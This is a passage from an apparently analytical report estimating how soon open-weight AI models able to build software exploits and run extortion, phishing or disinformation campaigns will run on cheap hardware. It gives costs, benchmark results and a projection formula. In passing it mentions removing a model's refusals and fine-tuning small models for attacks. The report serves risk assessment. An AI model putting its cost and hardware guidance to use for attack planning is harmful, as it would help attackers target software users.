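- The sexual extortion campaign needed about 100,000 fake nude images.

Puri measured how much computation small text, image and speech models did per step on a V100, an older data-centre GPU, then varied the number and length of the messages and the size of the model to produce ranges of estimates. Puri raised the top of each range tenfold to allow for steps the simulation had left out, and lowered the bottom tenfold to allow for more efficient ways of running the models. One V100 or one M2 Ultra, an Apple desktop chip, could handle most of each range. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the highest estimates.

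The simulation measures only computing, so it doesn't show whether the crimes would succeed. Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters write well enough to carry them out, but acknowledges that nobody has fully proved this. As some evidence, Puri cites an experiment in which models with only 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In the phishing case, the attacker already had access to the company's email accounts.

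Even if small models wrote too badly, the hardware barrier would provide little protection against the two written campaigns. Puri's largest simulated disinformation campaign needed 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. The Mac Studio that ran DeepSeek V3.1 at 21.1 tokens per second could write that much in five and a half days, and the campaign lasted at least 15 days. None of the four campaigns involved finding software flaws or developing biological weapons, so the study provides no evidence about harms that might need a much more capable model.

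### Testing Lambert's guess

Building working attacks on software is a harder test of how long the barrier lasts. In April 2026, Lambert estimated that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would need about 100 H100s, assuming it had about 8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out less than five months later, has 753 billion, under a tenth as many. In the Anthropic test that Blanco describes, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits, a success rate of 12%, and Claude Mythos Preview produced 56, a rate of 14%. Chance could explain the difference.

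Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters. The table compares both models with Lambert's estimate, using rental prices of $2 to $4 per GPU per hour for the two existing models. The figures for Flash assume 4-bit storage, which takes about 170 GB.

| | Lambert's estimate | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 trillion | 753 billion | 320 billion |
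| GPUs | about 100 H100s | 8 H200s | 2 H200s |
| Rent per day | about $10,000 | $384 to $768 | $96 to $192 |

Lambert's arithmetic is still reasonable for a model of 8 trillion parameters. His mistake was to assume that an open-weight model would have to be as large as Mythos to match it at building exploits. That assumption looked safer in May, when Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could use 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to take over the target program, and that no other model it tested under the same conditions could do so with any of them.

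Flash also built a reliable exploit for the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news report on Anthropic's analysis. One success at that price doesn't establish the usual cost, because an attacker also pays for failed attempts. Epoch AI puts the cost of its Firefox exploits at roughly $1,000 each. The full GLM-5.3 built them from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

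GLM-5.3 is weaker at multi-stage attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 such scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed ones. Lambert's guess was therefore wrong about building exploits, but less clearly wrong about multi-stage attacks.

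### Why CAISI's results look less favourable

US government tests from the same summer put open-weight models further behind. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, before Mythos Preview. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 could not run an attacker's code on the target for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20.

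The difference arose mainly because these were different models. GLM-5.3 has the same number of parameters as GLM-5.2, but the extra post-training more than doubled its ExploitBench score. Kimi K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.3 and scored only 32%. An assessor who ranked the three models by size would have badly misjudged their ability to build exploits.

The estimate also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April. In Z.ai's own ExploitBench tests, the newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5%, well above GLM-5.3's 54.4%. So GLM-5.3 can be close to one closed model and still be far behind the best ones. Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 nearly match the government's, which makes Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 easier to believe.

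The tests also count different things. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program or gaining control of part of its memory, so Kimi K3 could have scored 32% without completing a single exploit. Anthropic's figure of 50 counts only complete exploits. The two institutes also ran only a few tests because Kimi K3 was available only in limited ways, and the model's overall cyber rating relies on ExploitBench alone.

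Kimi K3 did better on a simulated company network than its exploit results suggest. A full attack on the network, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack.

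CAISI has since tested GLM-5.3 itself. In its 17 September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues quote, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

When an ability first appears in a closed model, the hardware barrier matters only once an open-weight model has it too. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models after four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

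The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on and because a model may stop making progress due to bad planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

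The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models on other hosts, so its actual costs may have been different. Renting eight H200s to avoid those hosts costs $384 a day, about the list price of eight 100-million-token runs with GLM-5.2.

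AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In October, after GLM-5.3 came out, Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and six to seven months before that is January or February, before Mythos Preview. So although GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, it apparently hadn't come as close across Epoch AI's wider set of cyber tests.

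### From large hardware to a gaming GPU

The most useful figure for when the barrier ends is Epoch AI's estimate of how long frontier ability takes to reach a single consumer GPU. In August 2025, it found that anyone with a top gaming card such as the RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's page on open-weight models listed no newer estimate in late November 2026.

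Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models of any size trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months. Subtracting that from the 6 to 12 months gives a hardware barrier of roughly two to eight months, during which a new ability would be available in open weights but only on large hardware.

The barrier probably lasts longer than estimated for harms that take many steps. The two estimates come from different years, and the one for consumer GPUs relies on question-and-answer tests and ratings of chat answers. Epoch AI notes that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so these models may be further behind in real use. A long attack also needs a model that can plan and recover from mistakes over hundreds of steps, and AISI found a wider gap on its networks than on its short tasks. An assessor should treat the range of two to eight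 months as a warning that the barrier can be short, and make a separate projection for the harm in question.

### A method for projecting the date

To make the projection, the assessor chooses a harmful ability, a model that has it, and a piece of hardware that the assessor thinks the people in question could afford.

1. Choose the harmful ability and a test for it, with a score that counts as good enough.
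2. Find the smallest open-weight model that reaches that score, after removing its refusals.
3. Work out how many parameters fit on the cheaper hardware, with some memory left for the cache and the software.
4. Estimate how quickly the size needed for this ability is falling, with a high and a low figure.
5. Calculate the time until a capable model fits:

months = 12 × log(parameters now ÷ parameters that fit) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

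If the required size falls fivefold each year, the yearly reduction is 5.

Suppose the assessor is worried about open-weight models that can build complete exploits as well as Mythos Preview does. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is the smallest open-weight model with a published result close to that level. Flash, with 320 billion, has built at least one exploit, but one success isn't enough to establish how often it succeeds. The assessor can estimate how long the barrier lasts from both sizes, treating Flash as the more pessimistic starting point.

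An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory. If 8 GB is left free, the other 24 GB can hold about 45 billion parameters at 4.25 bits each. A single H200 has 141 GB, and with 21 GB left free it can hold about 226 billion. Renting an H200 at $2 an hour costs $48 a day.

Puri's study suggests that the model size needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* reports that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but they fall for other reasons too, so 5 is a reasonable middle value for size. A factor of 3 allows for the possibility that exploit building is harder to fit into a small model than the abilities those studies measured. The table gives months from September 2026, rounded to the nearest whole number.

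| Yearly reduction in size | One H200, starting from Flash | One H200, starting from GLM-5.3 | One RTX 5090, starting from Flash | One RTX 5090, starting from GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 times | 3 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 times | 4 | 13 | 21 | 31 |

A model this good at building exploits could therefore fit on one rented H200 between November 2026 and October 2027, and on a gaming GPU between July 2027 and April 2029. In a talk described by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman gave a forecast within the second range. He predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called that prediction conservative. For it to come true, the parameter count would have to fall from 753 billion to 45 billion in 18 months, or by a factor of about 6.5 per year.

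Comparing Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3 would give an unreliable estimate of the yearly reduction. It would imply a fall from 8 trillion parameters to 753 billion in five months, far faster than any in the table, but the 8 trillion is Lambert's guess. Even if that guess is right, Mythos Preview may have been much larger than it needed to be for building exploits.

The starting size is often too high as well. Evaluators mostly test the most capable new models, so a smaller one that nobody has tested may already be good enough. The assessor can check by running the same test on progressively smaller models until one fails. An attacker could also fine-tune a small model for one skill and accept that it gets worse at other tasks.

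Some attackers won't need to wait until a model fits on a GPU. At 4 bits, GLM-5.3 takes up about 400 GB, which already fits on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. Whether such a machine is fast enough depends on how much text the task requires. If Epoch AI's $1,000 per exploit mostly paid for tokens at Z.ai's list prices, and its agent read and wrote in the same proportions as the coding agents in *TokTier*, the agent wrote about 11 million tokens per exploit. Wang and colleagues' two-processor server would need about a week for that. The Optane workstation, which writes 4 tokens per second, would need about a month for the writing alone.

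The barrier could also last longer than the table suggests. The price of ordinary memory appears to have risen sharply since 2025, and more expensive hardware would delay when casual users can afford a suitable machine. Developers might also leave cyber tasks out of small models' training, or stop publishing the weights of models that are good at them. The projection assumes that developers do neither.

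An assessor should repeat the calculation whenever a smaller model passes the test, because a measurement can then replace a projection. Only one of the six estimates for a gaming GPU is longer than two years. A developer whose release decision depends on the barrier lasting that long would need strong evidence that the model size needed for the ability in question shrinks unusually slowly.
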